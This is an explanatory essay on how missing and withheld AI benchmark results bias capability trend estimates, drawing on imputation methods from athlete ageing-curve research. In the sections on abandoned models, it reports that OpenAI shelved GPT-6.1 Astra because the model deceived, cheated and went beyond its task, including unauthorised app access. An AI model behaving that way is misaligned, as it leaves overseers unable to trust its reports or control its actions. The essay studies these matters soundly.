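# Missing AI Evaluation Results and Capability Trends: Can Imputation Correct for Unreported Runs and Abandoned Models?

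## Missing results and the statistics of dropout

Most of what the public knows about what AI models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, outside testers and leaderboards add more, and researchers fit trend lines to the collected scores to estimate how fast models are improving. Some results are missing from this record because developers test versions of a model that nobody outside the company sees, leave some scores out of their announcements, and sometimes drop a model before release. If the missing results are mostly weak, does the published record overstate progress, and can statistics correct for it?

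Statisticians have studied missing data for fifty years, in clinical trials, opinion surveys and, more recently, athletes' careers, where the data have gaps because weak players leave the league. A common tool is multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with random draws from a model, analyses each completed dataset and pools the results. Whether it works depends on why the values are missing.

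It also depends on what "progress" means. The average trend is the change over time in the mean capability of all models, weak or strong, in a stated population, such as every language model trained by a given set of companies. The frontier trend is the change over time in the best capability any model has reached so far, so a model affects it only by beating all earlier ones.

Suppose three models finish training in the same year with true scores of 70, 60 and 35, and the developer of the weakest publishes nothing. The published average is 65 and the full average is 55, but the best score is 70 either way. Adding the missing weak model therefore lowers that year's average but doesn't change the true frontier. If every year's published average is ten points too high, the trend line through the averages still has the right slope. The slope is too steep only if the overstatement grows over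 the years, and too shallow if it shrinks because developers hide fewer failures than they used to.

### Four kinds of absence

The most visible kind of missing result is a benchmark score left out for a public model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores from release posts, technical reports and leaderboards, and by May 2026 had a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks. Only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells, or 7.6 percent, held a score. Many cells are surely blank just because few people go back to run an obscure test on an old model. But nobody can tell from a blank alone whether the test was never run or somebody ran it and disliked the result. The blanks are also unevenly spread, because popular models on popular benchmarks are heavily over-represented among the reported scores.

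In a larger collection of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Cards* that 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs with a published score had it from only one party. If that party had not reported the score, it would be missing. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence of strategic non-reporting.

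A private variant is a version of a model that its developer tests without publishing the score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that developers run the same benchmarks repeatedly on checkpoints (copies saved during training) and on variants trained under different settings, so the scores in a release post are a small fraction of those the developer collected. The developer picks which version to release, and the private variants plausibly did worse, at least on whatever the developer was picking for.

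An abandoned model is one whose developer stopped its training or release before it reached the public. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high level of deception and willingness to go beyond the task, not to weak scores. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help.

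The Associated Press called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026). It also reported OpenAI's statement that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence probably helps on long tasks, so the trait that delayed this model's release may also have raised its scores. Delta, the assumed gap between the average reported result and the average unreported one, could therefore be negative for models like it.

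A retired model was released to the public, but its developer no longer offers it or testers no longer run it. Its old scores stay in the record, but it has no scores on newer benchmarks. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) describes a table of results on individual test questions for 18 frontier models (the most capable of their time). Of the 1,106,964 results, 47,521 (4.29 percent) were missing, partly because some checkpoints were no longer available. A record covering several years would presumably have more such gaps.

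For a statistician, these cases differ mainly in how much other data is available. If a public or retired model is missing a score, its other scores can be used to estimate it. A private variant or an abandoned model usually has no available scores, and outsiders may not know that it existed. The standard theory of missing data starts from a complete list of units, each marked present or absent. Such a list is easy to write down for the benchmark scores of public models, but somebody would first have to compile one for abandoned models.

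### Missing completely at random, at random, and not at random

Let Y be a model's score on a benchmark, and let R equal 1 if somebody reported that score and 0 if nobody did. Y_obs stands for all the scores in the table with R = 1, and Y_mis for all those with R = 0, which exist in principle but which the analyst cannot see. X stands for known facts other than scores, such as the developer and the release date. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. The answer depends on what affects the probability that R = 1.

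Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of being missing depends on no result, seen or unseen:

P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, X) = P(R | X)

Gaps of this kind arise when an evaluator hits a provider's rate limit halfway through a batch and loses some models' results, as long as the limit is equally likely to affect good and bad models.

Scores are missing at random (MAR) when, given the data that were observed, the chance of being missing does not depend on the missing values:

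P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, X) = P(R | Y_obs, X)

The term "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because the gaps can follow a clear pattern. Suppose a leaderboard runs an expensive new test only on models that scored above 60 on an older one. Results will then be missing far more often for weak models than for strong ones. But they are still missing at random, because the older scores are public and fully account for which models were tested.

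Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of being missing depends on the missing value even after accounting for the observed data. Y_mis then cannot be dropped from P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, X). For example, a developer might run the new test, see a poor score and leave it out of the release post. Two models with identical published results can then differ in whether the new score appears because one did worse on the new test.

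Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, note that Rubin's 1976 paper does not mention "missing completely at random" (MCAR). Rubin wrote instead of data being "observed at random", and MCAR is that condition combined with "missing at random" (MAR).

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) has already applied all three categories to single test questions in simulations. It gives slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as examples of MCAR, and simulates MNAR by hiding every wrong answer on a random selection of questions. It also cites safety refusals as a motive for the MNAR case. Refusals can fit either category because they bias the analysis only if the model would have done differently on the refused questions than on the rest, for example by getting most of them wrong, and an empty response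 doesn't show whether it would have.

Statisticians call dropout informative when a unit leaves a record for a reason related to the results it would have had. The term was in use by 1994, when *Informative Drop‐Out in Longitudinal Data Analysis* (Diggle and Kenward, 1994) examined repeated measurements on the same subjects. The paper combined a model of the measurements with a model of dropout, in which the probability of dropping out can depend on the measurement that is missing as a result. In the terms above, this dropout is MNAR.

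### What "ignorable" means, and why the record cannot confirm it

A full account of an incomplete table needs two models, one for the scores, with parameters θ, and one for the reporting, with parameters ψ. The missing scores appear in both, so in general the analyst has to average over every value they might have had, weighting each by how likely a developer would have been to withhold it. Under MAR the withholding probability does not vary with the missing score. It comes out of the average as a constant, and the likelihood splits into a product:

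L(θ, ψ) = f(Y_obs | X, θ) × P(R | Y_obs, X, ψ)

The left-hand factor now contains everything about the scores, so an analyst who wants only θ can drop the other factor. "Ignorable" means that the analyst may leave out the model of the reporting process, not that the gaps may be ignored or the incomplete rows thrown away.

Rubin also required θ and ψ to be "distinct", meaning that knowing one set of parameters puts no restriction on the other. This result covers only likelihood and Bayesian methods. For inferences from sampling distributions, Rubin required the data to be observed at random as well. Seaman and colleagues note that Rubin's definition of missing at random concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later writers require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Many textbooks blur this distinction. The weaker version is enough for a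 Bayesian estimate from one record, but the stronger one is needed for claims about how often an interval would cover the truth in repeated samples.

MAR is thus an assumption about scores nobody has seen. It holds that among models with the same observed results, the unreported scores are distributed like the reported ones. Suppose a group of models all scored 70 on an old test, and half of them have published scores on a new test, spread evenly between 50 and 60. Two explanations fit this published record equally well. The whole group's scores could be spread evenly between 50 and 60, with half the developers never having run the new test, in which case the missing scores would average 55. Or the true scores could be spread evenly from 40 to 60, with developers withholding everything below 50, in which case the missing scores would average 45.

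Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that this holds in general. Any fitted MNAR model can be written as the product of the frequency of each pattern of gaps, the distribution of the observed values within each pattern, and the distribution of the missing values given the observed ones. The data constrain only the first two, so one can replace the third with the distribution that MAR would imply. The new model is MAR and fits the observed data exactly as well as the old one.

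Diggle and Kenward proposed likelihood ratio tests for informative dropout and reported evidence of it in all three of their examples, two from dairy cattle and one from a depression trial. Kenward also co-authored the 2008 theorem. Molenberghs and colleagues say such tests are conditional on the MNAR model being right, which nobody can check.

The same limit applies to a seemingly more practical check. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores in their table and predicted them from the others, with a median error of 4.6 points. This is good evidence that benchmark scores are predictable from one another. But every score they hid had been published, so the check does not test whether withheld scores follow the same pattern.

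### Multiple imputation and Rubin's rules

An analyst who is willing to assume MAR can use multiple imputation to produce estimates. Nguyen and Matthews (2022) apply the method to baseball careers in *Filling in the Gaps* and describe it in three steps. First, the analyst fits a model that predicts missing values from observed ones and fills every gap with a random draw from it, repeating this to make m completed copies of the dataset. Second, the analyst runs the intended analysis, such as fitting a trend line, separately on each copy as though no data had been missing. Third, the analyst pools the m results into one.

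The imputed values have to be drawn at random. *Coresets Before Score Sets* used a predictive model to fill most of its gaps with a single value each, which may do little harm when 4 percent of a table is missing and the purpose isn't to estimate a trend. For a trend estimate with a margin of error, this is risky because the analysis then treats a guess as a measurement. With several random draws, the differences between the completed copies of the table show how much the estimate depends on guesswork.

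The formulas for pooling go by the name of Rubin's rules. Write Q_i for the estimate from copy i and U_i for its variance, the square of its standard error. The pooled estimate is the plain mean:

Q = (Q_1 + … + Q_m) / m

Its total variance is

T = U + (1 + 1/m)B

where U is the average of the U_i, and B is the variance between the estimates, that is, the sum of the squared differences (Q_i − Q)² divided by m − 1. Stef van Buuren's textbook, in the section *Why and when multiple imputation works*, traces T to three sources. U is the ordinary uncertainty of working from a sample. B is the extra uncertainty due to missing values. B/m is there because a finite number of random draws gives only an approximate mean, and without it the intervals come out too short when m is small.

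In an invented example, three completed datasets give average trends of 7.4, 8.0 and 9.2 points a year, with variances of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.55.

- The pooled trend is (7.4 + 8.0 + 9.2) / 3 = 8.2 points a year.
- The within-copy variance is U = (0.50 + 0.45 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.50.
- The differences from the mean are −0.8, −0.2 and 1.0, so B = (0.64 + 0.04 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.84.
- The total variance is T = 0.50 + (4/3) × 0.84 = 1.62, and the standard error is its square root, about 1.27.

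With so few imputations, the 95 percent interval is calculated from a t-distribution, here with about 4.2 degrees of freedom, and runs from 4.7 to 11.7 points a year. An analyst who had filled the gaps only once and happened to get the middle dataset would have reported 8.0, with an interval of roughly 6.7 to 9.3. The share of T that comes from the missing data is 1.12 / 1.62, or 69 percent. By the textbook's rule of thumb, when this share exceeds one half, the imputation model influences the result more than the model the analyst set out to fit.

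More imputations reduce T, but only up to a point. Analysts traditionally made three, five or ten, and the textbook now suggests a higher number, such as fifty. With fifty imputations and the same U and B, T would fall from 1.62 to about 1.36. No number of imputations can bring it below U + B, which is 1.34.

None of these terms measures the chance that the imputation model is wrong. If developers did withhold every score below 50 in the earlier example of models that scored 70 on the old test, an analyst who assumes MAR would fit the imputation model to the published scores and fill the gaps with draws between 50 and 60. These draws would average 55, while the true missing scores average 45. The error would average ten points in every completed dataset. B measures only the variation between datasets, so it does not include an error they all share, and the interval can be narrow but far from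 the true value. For data that may be MNAR, the same textbook, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, recommends finding out more about why the values are missing or running a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the estimate under a range of assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

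## How imputation corrects the career curves of athletes

An ageing curve shows how athletes perform, on average, at each age. The simplest way to draw one is to average the scores of everyone who played at that age. Suppose three players score 100, 90 and 80 at age 30, each loses five points by 35, and the league drops anyone who scores below 78. At 35 only the first two are left, with 95 and 85. The average is 90 at both ages, so the curve is flat even though every player got worse.

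This error is called survivor bias. Professional ice hockey has a more extreme case. Schuckers, Lopez and Macdonald (2021), in *Estimation of Player Aging Curves Using Regression and Imputation*, collected the records of 2,276 forwards who played in the National Hockey League (NHL). About 63 percent were in the league at age 23 or 24, but only about 9 percent at 18 or at 36. A smooth curve through the observed scores, with no adjustment for who was playing, starts to climb again at about 33, because by then only very good forwards are left.

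### One thousand simulated baseball careers

Nguyen and Matthews asked what the ageing curve of baseball hitters would look like if every player had played every season from 21 to 39. Nobody can know this for real players, so they first simulated careers for which they did know the answer. Their measure was OPS (on-base plus slugging), which combines how often a batter reaches base with how powerfully he hits. They put it on a transformed scale, fitted the following model to real records, and used the estimated variances to generate 1,000 complete careers:

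Y_pq = (β0 + b_p) + β1 X_q + β2 X_q² + ε_pq

Y_pq is the performance of player p at age X_q. The β terms describe a curve with the same shape for everyone. The term b_p, with variance τ², moves a player's whole curve up or down by a fixed amount, and ε_pq, with variance σ², is the luck of a single season.

They then deleted seasons under four rules and compared the average curve of the remaining players with the true curve. The errors below are mean absolute errors, the average distance between the two curves on the transformed scale.

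| Who drops out | Kind of absence | Error without imputation | Error after imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players whose average over any four years falls below 0.55 | MAR | 0.031 | none given |
| Players whose average from 21 to 25 is below 0.55, who then leave | MAR | 0.019 | 0.0039 |
| A random quarter of players, at age 30 | MCAR | 0.00074 | none given |
| Players whose average from 21 to 25 would be below 0.55, who don't reach the league until 25 | MNAR | none given | none given |

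Random retirement barely changed the curve. The two rules that removed players for poor past results made the curve too high, and late promotion made it too high at the start of careers. Ignoring dropout also delayed the estimated peak to age 29.

To fill the gaps under the early-career rule, Nguyen and Matthews used a multilevel imputation model, which treats seasons as grouped within players. The model used age as its only predictor and gave each player his own season-to-season variance. They made five completed datasets, averaged the players at each age within each one, and pooled the results with Rubin's rules. The error fell from 0.019 to 0.0039. The pooled curve had the right shape but was slightly too low in mid-career.

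Imputation worked because the data included all five seasons that determined who left. Those seasons show roughly how far below the common curve a player sits, and the players who stayed show how the curve continues. The model also allows for bad luck. In the simple case where the variances are known, the best estimate of a player's shift after n seasons is his average distance from the curve multiplied by nτ² / (nτ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of talent and σ² is the variance of one season's luck. If σ² is twice τ², five seasons give a multiplier of 5/7, or 0.71. A player who batted 0.10 below the curve for five years would get imputed seasons averaging about 0.07 below it.

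Nguyen and Matthews report an imputed curve for only one rule, and that rule is MAR by construction, as the imputation assumes. The result therefore does not show that the method can handle MNAR dropout. Late promotion is the only rule they call MNAR, and for it they report only the bias without imputation. Imputation might have done fairly well there too, since a late arrival's seasons after 25 reveal his fixed shift, but that would depend heavily on the simulation's assumption that the shift never changes. The simulated careers also came from a normal model with player-level shifts, closely related to the imputation model, and real careers may not fit such a model as well.

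### From simulated players to real ones

Nguyen and Matthews then applied the same settings to 2,323 hitters who debuted in the major leagues in 1985 or later. Imputation lowered the average curve and moved its peak from age 30 to 26. They concluded that hitters decline faster than the observed seasons suggest.

For real players, there is no true career curve to check the imputed one against. In the simulation, the imputed values could be compared with the complete data, and the two distributions matched well. Real players' imputed values can be compared only with values from the seasons they played. A good match there wouldn't be reassuring, because the unplayed seasons ought to be worse.

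Another reason to doubt MAR here is that Nguyen and Matthews counted a season as missing if the player had fewer than 100 plate appearances (turns at bat). If a hitter starts the year badly and loses his place after 60 turns, his season is missing and his bad results never enter the imputation model. This is probably common. In The Hardball Times' *How do baseball players age?* (2009), Mitchel Lichtman tabulated batters who had played one season between 1950 and 2008 but not the next. Those who played at 25 but not at 26 had averaged only 55 plate appearances in the earlier season and had batted 28 runs below average per 500 appearances. Every such group up to age 33 averaged under 100 appearances. With a threshold of 100, many of these seasons would be missing because the player batted poorly.

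### A ceiling on imputed hockey scores

Schuckers and colleagues tried to use one thing that everybody knows about absent players, which is that most of them weren't good enough. They wrote performance as

Y_it = g(t) + f(i,t) + ε_it

where g(t) is the average curve at age t, f(i,t) is an adjustment for player i, and ε_it is noise. In the simplest version the adjustment is a constant for each player, known as a player effect. Their imputation puts a ceiling on how good a missing season can be:

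1. Fit the model to the observed seasons only. Keep its prediction for every player at every age, and the standard deviation of its errors.
2. Find the 75th percentile of the observed scores at each age and smooth these values into a ceiling.
3. Draw each missing score from a normal distribution whose mean is the model's prediction, allowing no value above the ceiling. Statisticians call this a truncated normal distribution.
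4. Refit the model to the observed and imputed scores together.
5. Throw the imputed scores away and draw new ones from the refitted model, with the same ceiling.
6. Fit the model once more and report its g(t).

The second round is meant to dilute the influence of the first fit, which used only surviving players. Schuckers and colleagues chose the 75th percentile after finding that the 20th and the 50th gave worse estimates. They also ran a version with no ceiling. Both versions produce one completed dataset, so they are single imputation, and Schuckers and colleagues suggest multiple imputation as a possible improvement.

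They tested ten methods on simulated players aged 18 to 40 whose true average curve peaked at 25. To decide who was in the league at age t, they gave each player a weight

ρ_it = exp(Y_i,18 + Y_i,19 + … + Y_it)

and drew a fixed number of players for that age, with each player's chance of selection proportional to his weight. The sum runs up to and includes the current season. Take two players with identical totals up to 29, one of whom would score +1 at age 30 and the other −1. The first has e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the second, and the scores that make the difference are ones the analyst may never see. The sum also includes earlier seasons in which the player was out of the league. Schuckers and colleagues don't classify this rule, but by Rubin's definitions it is MNAR.

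Two methods did best at nearly every age. One fitted a flexible curve with player effects to the observed seasons without imputation, and the other used the same model with imputation but no ceiling. With 1,000 players, both had a root mean squared error (a typical distance from the true curve) of 0.05 at age 26, 0.12 at 36 and 0.37 at 40, where the noise in a single season has a standard deviation of 1. Their errors differed by no more than 0.01 at any age. Both methods also came closest to the true curve's shape.

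Methods that ignore the selection rule probably did so well under MNAR because the rule uses a sum over many seasons. By age 30 the sum covers 13 seasons, and a player's constant ability counts in all of them. At the middle setting for how much players differ, ability accounts for about 88 percent of the variation in the sum, and the luck of the current season for less than 1 percent. The rule is therefore MNAR in form, but in practice it selects mostly on a stable trait that the observed seasons reveal. A league that dropped players after a sudden loss of form would be a much harder test.

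The versions with a ceiling did worse because a ceiling can only lower imputed scores, and here the scores drawn without one were already about right on average. Truncation lowers the average draw by about 0.06 standard deviations when a player's prediction is two standard deviations below the ceiling, and by 0.80 when it is exactly at the ceiling. Players in this simulation also qualified for the league on accumulated results, so a player with weak past results could be out of the league while performing above the ceiling.

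A ceiling may still be right for real hockey. When Schuckers and colleagues applied their methods to the 2,276 forwards, using points per game relative to the league average, the curves of the two best methods were indistinguishable and the truncated ones lay below them. If NHL teams select players strictly on current form, the lower curves could be closer to the truth. The simulation can't show whether they are, because its ranking of the methods depends on the selection rule its designers chose.

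### Why imputing from the fitted model changes so little

The near-identical errors of the two best methods have a simple explanation. Suppose an analyst fits a curve with player effects by least squares, choosing the values η that make the sum of squared errors over the observed seasons as small as possible. Call the result η̂. Now fill every missing season with its prediction from η̂ and fit the same model again. The new sum to minimise is

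Σ_observed (Y − η)² + Σ_missing (η̂ − η)²

The analyst chose η̂ to minimize the first part, and the second part also has its lowest possible value, zero, at η̂. The second fit therefore returns exactly the same curve, however many seasons were missing. The imputed values came from the model fitted to the observed seasons, so they add no information to those seasons.

Schuckers and colleagues imputed random draws instead of exact predictions. This adds scatter around η̂ with a mean of zero, which largely cancels over thousands of imputed seasons. A ceiling adds new information, or at least a new assumption, and it moves the curve because the draws no longer average η̂.

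In the baseball simulation, by contrast, imputation removed four-fifths of the error. The result differs because Nguyen and Matthews compared imputation with a plain average of whoever was still playing, with no player effects. Their imputation model had player-level terms, so filling in the missing seasons carried that information into the average. A model with player effects, fitted directly to the observed seasons, would probably have come about as close to the true curve. They don't report that comparison, but the theory of ignorable dropout predicts this result.

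Real data suggest the same thing. FanGraphs' *Joint Model of the WAR Aging Curve* used major league seasons from 2015 to 2024, excluding 2020, and measured players by WAR (wins above replacement, an estimate of how many more wins a player adds than a readily available substitute would). The plain average for batters peaked at age 30. A mixed model, which gives each player his own level and rate of change, put the peak at 27.2 without imputing any seasons after retirement. This closes most of the gap between 30 and the 26 that Nguyen and Matthews got from imputation, although the two analyses used different measures and different years.

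Imputation can still add information when the imputation model uses data that the final analysis leaves out. Nguyen and Matthews suggest including other batting statistics, such as home run and walk rates. If those fell before a player's OPS did, they would help predict his OPS in the seasons he never played.

### Does survivor bias overstate ageing or understate it?

Lichtman filled in missing seasons well before Nguyen and Matthews did, and his correction went the other way, moving the peak slightly later and making the decline after it a little flatter. The two corrections started from different uncorrected curves.

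Lichtman started with the paired-season method, which takes everyone who played two consecutive seasons, averages the change from the first to the second, and chains these changes into a curve. (Baseball analysts call this the "delta method", but it is unrelated to the delta between reported and unreported results.) Because the method compares each player with himself, it avoids the error in the three-player example, but luck can still distort its results. Lichtman imagines 100 marginal hitters whose true batting average is .220. By chance, half of them hit .180 one year and half hit .260, and only the .260 hitters keep their jobs. The next year those 50 hit .220. The method records a decline of 40 points, although nobody's ability has changed.

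To correct for this, Lichtman gave every player who disappeared a "phantom" next season. He took a weighted average of the player's last three years, with the most recent counting most, and pulled it towards five runs below the league average, reasoning that a player without a job is probably worse than a typical one. His article is about the size of the decline from one season to the next, which he argued survivor bias exaggerates, although Nguyen and Matthews say he studied the height of the curve.

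Judge (2020), in *An Approach to Survivor Bias in Baseball* (Baseball Prospectus), found either no bias or a bias in the opposite direction, depending on how the dropouts differed from the survivors. He simulated hitters aged 31 to 35, with 2,000 survivors and 500 dropouts, and checked whether a regression on the survivors alone recovered the true yearly decline. In his first set of simulations, the dropouts were worse by a constant amount, between 40 and 300 points of OPS (a point is 0.001), and the two groups overlapped considerably. The regression recovered the true decline to within about a hundredth of a point a year.

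Judge calls this case MAR, but it doesn't fit the standard definition, because at any given age the missing players are worse than the observed ones and nothing else in the data accounts for the difference. The estimated decline is still correct because the gap is the same at every age, and a constant gap doesn't change the slope even when dropout is MNAR.

In the second set, everyone in the bottom 20 percent of the whole group dropped out. The survivors' curve now understated ageing by about 40 percent, whether the true decline was 5, 10 or 20 points a year. The formula for a truncated normal distribution gives almost the same figure. If the true average falls by one point while the cut-off stays fixed, the survivors' average falls by

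1 − λ(λ − α)

where α is the distance from the average to the cut-off in standard deviations and λ is the height of the normal curve at α divided by the share who survive. With a fifth of players below the cut-off, α is −0.84 and λ is 0.35, so the survivors' average falls by only 0.58 points. The other 42 percent of the decline is invisible. Judge removed nearly all of the bias by fitting a truncated normal model to the survivors, but this needed two outside facts, the share of players who had dropped out and the shape of the full distribution.

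Lichtman and Judge can therefore both be right. Comparing players with themselves exaggerates decline if teams drop players after an unlucky season. If teams instead apply a fixed standard, comparing the survivors at different ages hides decline. An analyst who doesn't know which process applies can easily correct in the wrong direction. Judge warns that imputation may make the problem worse, particularly if ageing has already distorted its input data.

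In a second article for Baseball Prospectus, Judge trained three methods on the seasons from 1977 to 2016 and tested them on 2017 to 2019. For players aged 36 to 41, the paired-season method had an average error of 0.136 in OPS. An approximation of a later version of Lichtman's correction cut this to 0.085, as did a flexible regression that controlled for each player's career average. Correcting for survivor bias therefore helped with the oldest players, but the test could only measure errors for players who were still playing. Judge partly addresses this by pointing out that some players, especially good fielders, keep their places for years after their hitting alone would have lost them the job. Their late seasons give some idea of how hitters who had stopped playing might have batted.

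### Models that include retirement

Some recent work models when players leave the league as well as how they perform. The FanGraphs article fits a joint model, which combines a model of how WAR changes with age and one of how WAR affects the timing of retirement. Adding the retirement model moved the batters' peak from age 27.2 to 26.5. For pitchers, the plain average peaked at 34, the mixed model at 27.7 and the joint model at 26.8. In both cases the player-level terms accounted for most of the correction, and the retirement model moved the peak by less than a year.

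That doesn't prove the remaining bias is small. The extra shift depends on the form the analyst chose for the link between performance and retirement, and the observed seasons can't confirm that choice, by a theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues.

Brahme and Franks (2026), in *Concave Processes for Multi-Task Career Trajectories*, built a larger model of the same kind for about 2,300 basketball players in the National Basketball Association (NBA), covering 17 statistics between 1997 and 2026. The most common career lasted a single season, and they consider the dropout likely to be informative. Each player p has a set of hidden traits, X_p, which determine both his performance curves and his risk of leaving at age a:

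h_p(a) = η_p exp(γ_p a)

Here η_p sets the player's baseline risk and γ_p sets how quickly it grows. Each extra year multiplies the risk by the same factor. Because both parameters depend on X_p, a short career is evidence about what kind of player someone was, and the model uses that evidence to estimate the seasons he didn't play.

The model links exit risk to performance only through a player's stable traits. A separate term covers unpredictable departures from his curve, such as the effects of an injury, but exit risk doesn't depend on that term, so the model doesn't account for a player who retires because he suddenly loses form. It is also hard to tell how much the exit model matters, because Brahme and Franks's main comparisons vary the shape of the performance curve and keep the exit model in place. When they hid players' final seasons and predicted them, intervals designed to cover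 95 percent of the hidden values covered 90.7 percent. As in Judge's tests, the hidden seasons were all ones that had been played.

Methods of this kind don't always model dropout. Peng, Guan and Zhao (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Joint Modeling of Athlete Performance Trajectories and Latent Peak Ages*, analysed 105,515 results from 3,229 track and field athletes. They too joined a performance curve to a survival model, but they modelled when an athlete peaked rather than when the career ended. In their simulations, the joint model had less bias than simpler methods when the records covered little of a career, and its intervals widened to reflect the lost information. However, their data came from all-time ranking lists, which include only performances good enough to qualify. Modelling when an athlete peaks doesn't correct for the missing weaker results.

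Whether to correct the curve depends on the question. FanGraphs points out that a team hiring a 34-year-old pitcher wants to know how pitchers who are still employed at 34 tend to change, which the uncorrected paired-season method estimates. A team forecasting the career of a 20-year-old needs the corrected curve, since he may not last until 34. Even the corrected curves describe only players who reached the league. Brahme and Franks note that their data include only players who appeared in at least one NBA game, so their estimates apply to players of NBA calibre, not to everyone who tried to reach the league.

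## Why missing at random fails for abandoned AI models

Borrowing the athletes' method for AI seems simple enough. Models take the place of players, release dates take the place of ages, and the analyst imputes whatever the published record lacks. Three features of the sports data made this reasonable:

1. The analyst could list everyone who had dropped out.
2. Each dropout had earlier results that helped to predict the missing ones.
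3. The record contained most of the results that had cost players their jobs.

An abandoned model usually has none of these. It is more like a minor-league prospect who never reached the major leagues than a retired batter, and the career curves exclude such prospects.

### Nobody outside has the roster

Schuckers and colleagues started with 2,276 forwards and knew which of them had not played at each age, so they could mark every absence as missing data. An outsider studying AI sees only the models that developers chose to show. Statisticians call this a truncated sample, meaning that it contains no record of the units that failed to qualify.

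The difference shows up in the likelihood. Let f(y) be the distribution of true scores over all models, π(y) the probability that a model scoring y reaches the public record, and p the average of π(y) over all models, which is the expected reported share. If the analyst has a list of N models, of which n are published, the likelihood is

L = f(y_1)π(y_1) × … × f(y_n)π(y_n) × (1 − p)^(N − n)

Without the list, all the analyst can write down is the probability of the published scores given that they were published:

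L = f(y_1)π(y_1) × … × f(y_n)π(y_n) / p^n

The factor (1 − p)^(N − n), which came from the unpublished models, no longer appears. The number of unpublished models is evidence of how harsh the filter is, even when nobody knows their scores.

One of the hockey methods shows how much that number matters. Schuckers and colleagues treated the players observed at a given age as the top slice of a larger population. If 400 of 1,000 players are in the league at 32, the 75th percentile of those 400 has 100 players above it, so it is the 90th percentile of the whole thousand. In general the q-th quantile of the n observed values sits at

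G = 1 − (n/N)(1 − q)

in the population of N. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the population mean is then the observed quantile minus Φ⁻¹(G) × σ, where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations.

Now suppose developers publish 40 models in a year, the 75th percentile of their scores is 70, and σ is 10. The estimated mean for all models depends heavily on N:

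| Models that existed | Published | Estimated mean of all models |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 63.3 |
| 80 | 40 | 58.5 |
| 400 | 40 | 50.4 |

The published scores are identical in all three rows. The method also assumes that no hidden model scored above the 75th percentile of the published scores. That is reasonable for hockey, but some of the cases below show that it is a poor assumption for AI.

MAR also becomes a stricter assumption when whole rows are missing. It lets the chance of being missing depend on anything the analyst has observed, but the analyst has observed nothing about an unknown model, including its score, developer or date. MAR then requires publication to be unrelated to the model's results, which is practically MCAR, and very few people would defend that assumption for AI developers.

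The closest thing to an estimate of how many models are missing is an estimate of spending on computing power. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly on research and development, and that the final training runs of released models took only a minority of the research and development spending. More recent figures are scarce. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) illustrates its proposal with an invented disclosure in which a company puts 66 percent of its compute into capabilities research.

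Even a precise share of compute would not give N. Suppose a developer spends 20 percent of its compute on training the one model it releases and 80 percent on models it doesn't release. The 80 percent could be four models as large as the released one, or 4,000 experiments each a thousandth of that size. The share of models reported would be one in five in the first case and one in 4,001 in the second. Most people would not count a small experiment as a model, so somebody has to decide what belongs in the population before counting it. Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a database of all its computing work, with the hours used and the type of work, which would come close to a roster.

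Giving outsiders access does not guarantee a public list either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The assessment was about the speed of AI research, but the same arrangement would help with abandoned models. An entry such as "one large model, finished in spring, results withheld" would let readers know that results are missing.

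### A developer's earlier models as past seasons

An abandoned model often has no public scores, whereas a batter who leaves the league at 33 may have ten seasons of results. The obvious substitute is to treat the developer as the player and its successive models as the seasons. The scores of OpenAI's earlier models would then be used to estimate the missing results of GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-6.1 Astra's missing score on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, could be estimated from earlier models. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6 percent, and OpenAI reported 65.7 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating the last score gives an estimate of 72.6 percent, and repeating the last improvement gives 79.5 percent. Neither estimate is unreasonable, but the 6.9-point improvement is between two product lines, Sol and Astra, and GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with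 75 for the older model. It is therefore unclear even how large one step of improvement is.

Sharing a version number is weak evidence that two models behave alike, because the number is a marketing decision. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra, which has the same version number as the abandoned model, including tests of whether Terra deceives users and respects warnings. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how the abandoned model would have behaved on the same tests.

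Extrapolation does worst on the results that matter most to the release decision. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing hard tasks, but worse on the two faults that stopped its release, deception and going beyond the task. A curve fitted to earlier models that had been improving on honesty would have predicted further improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the model released in November also did slightly worse on some biology tests.

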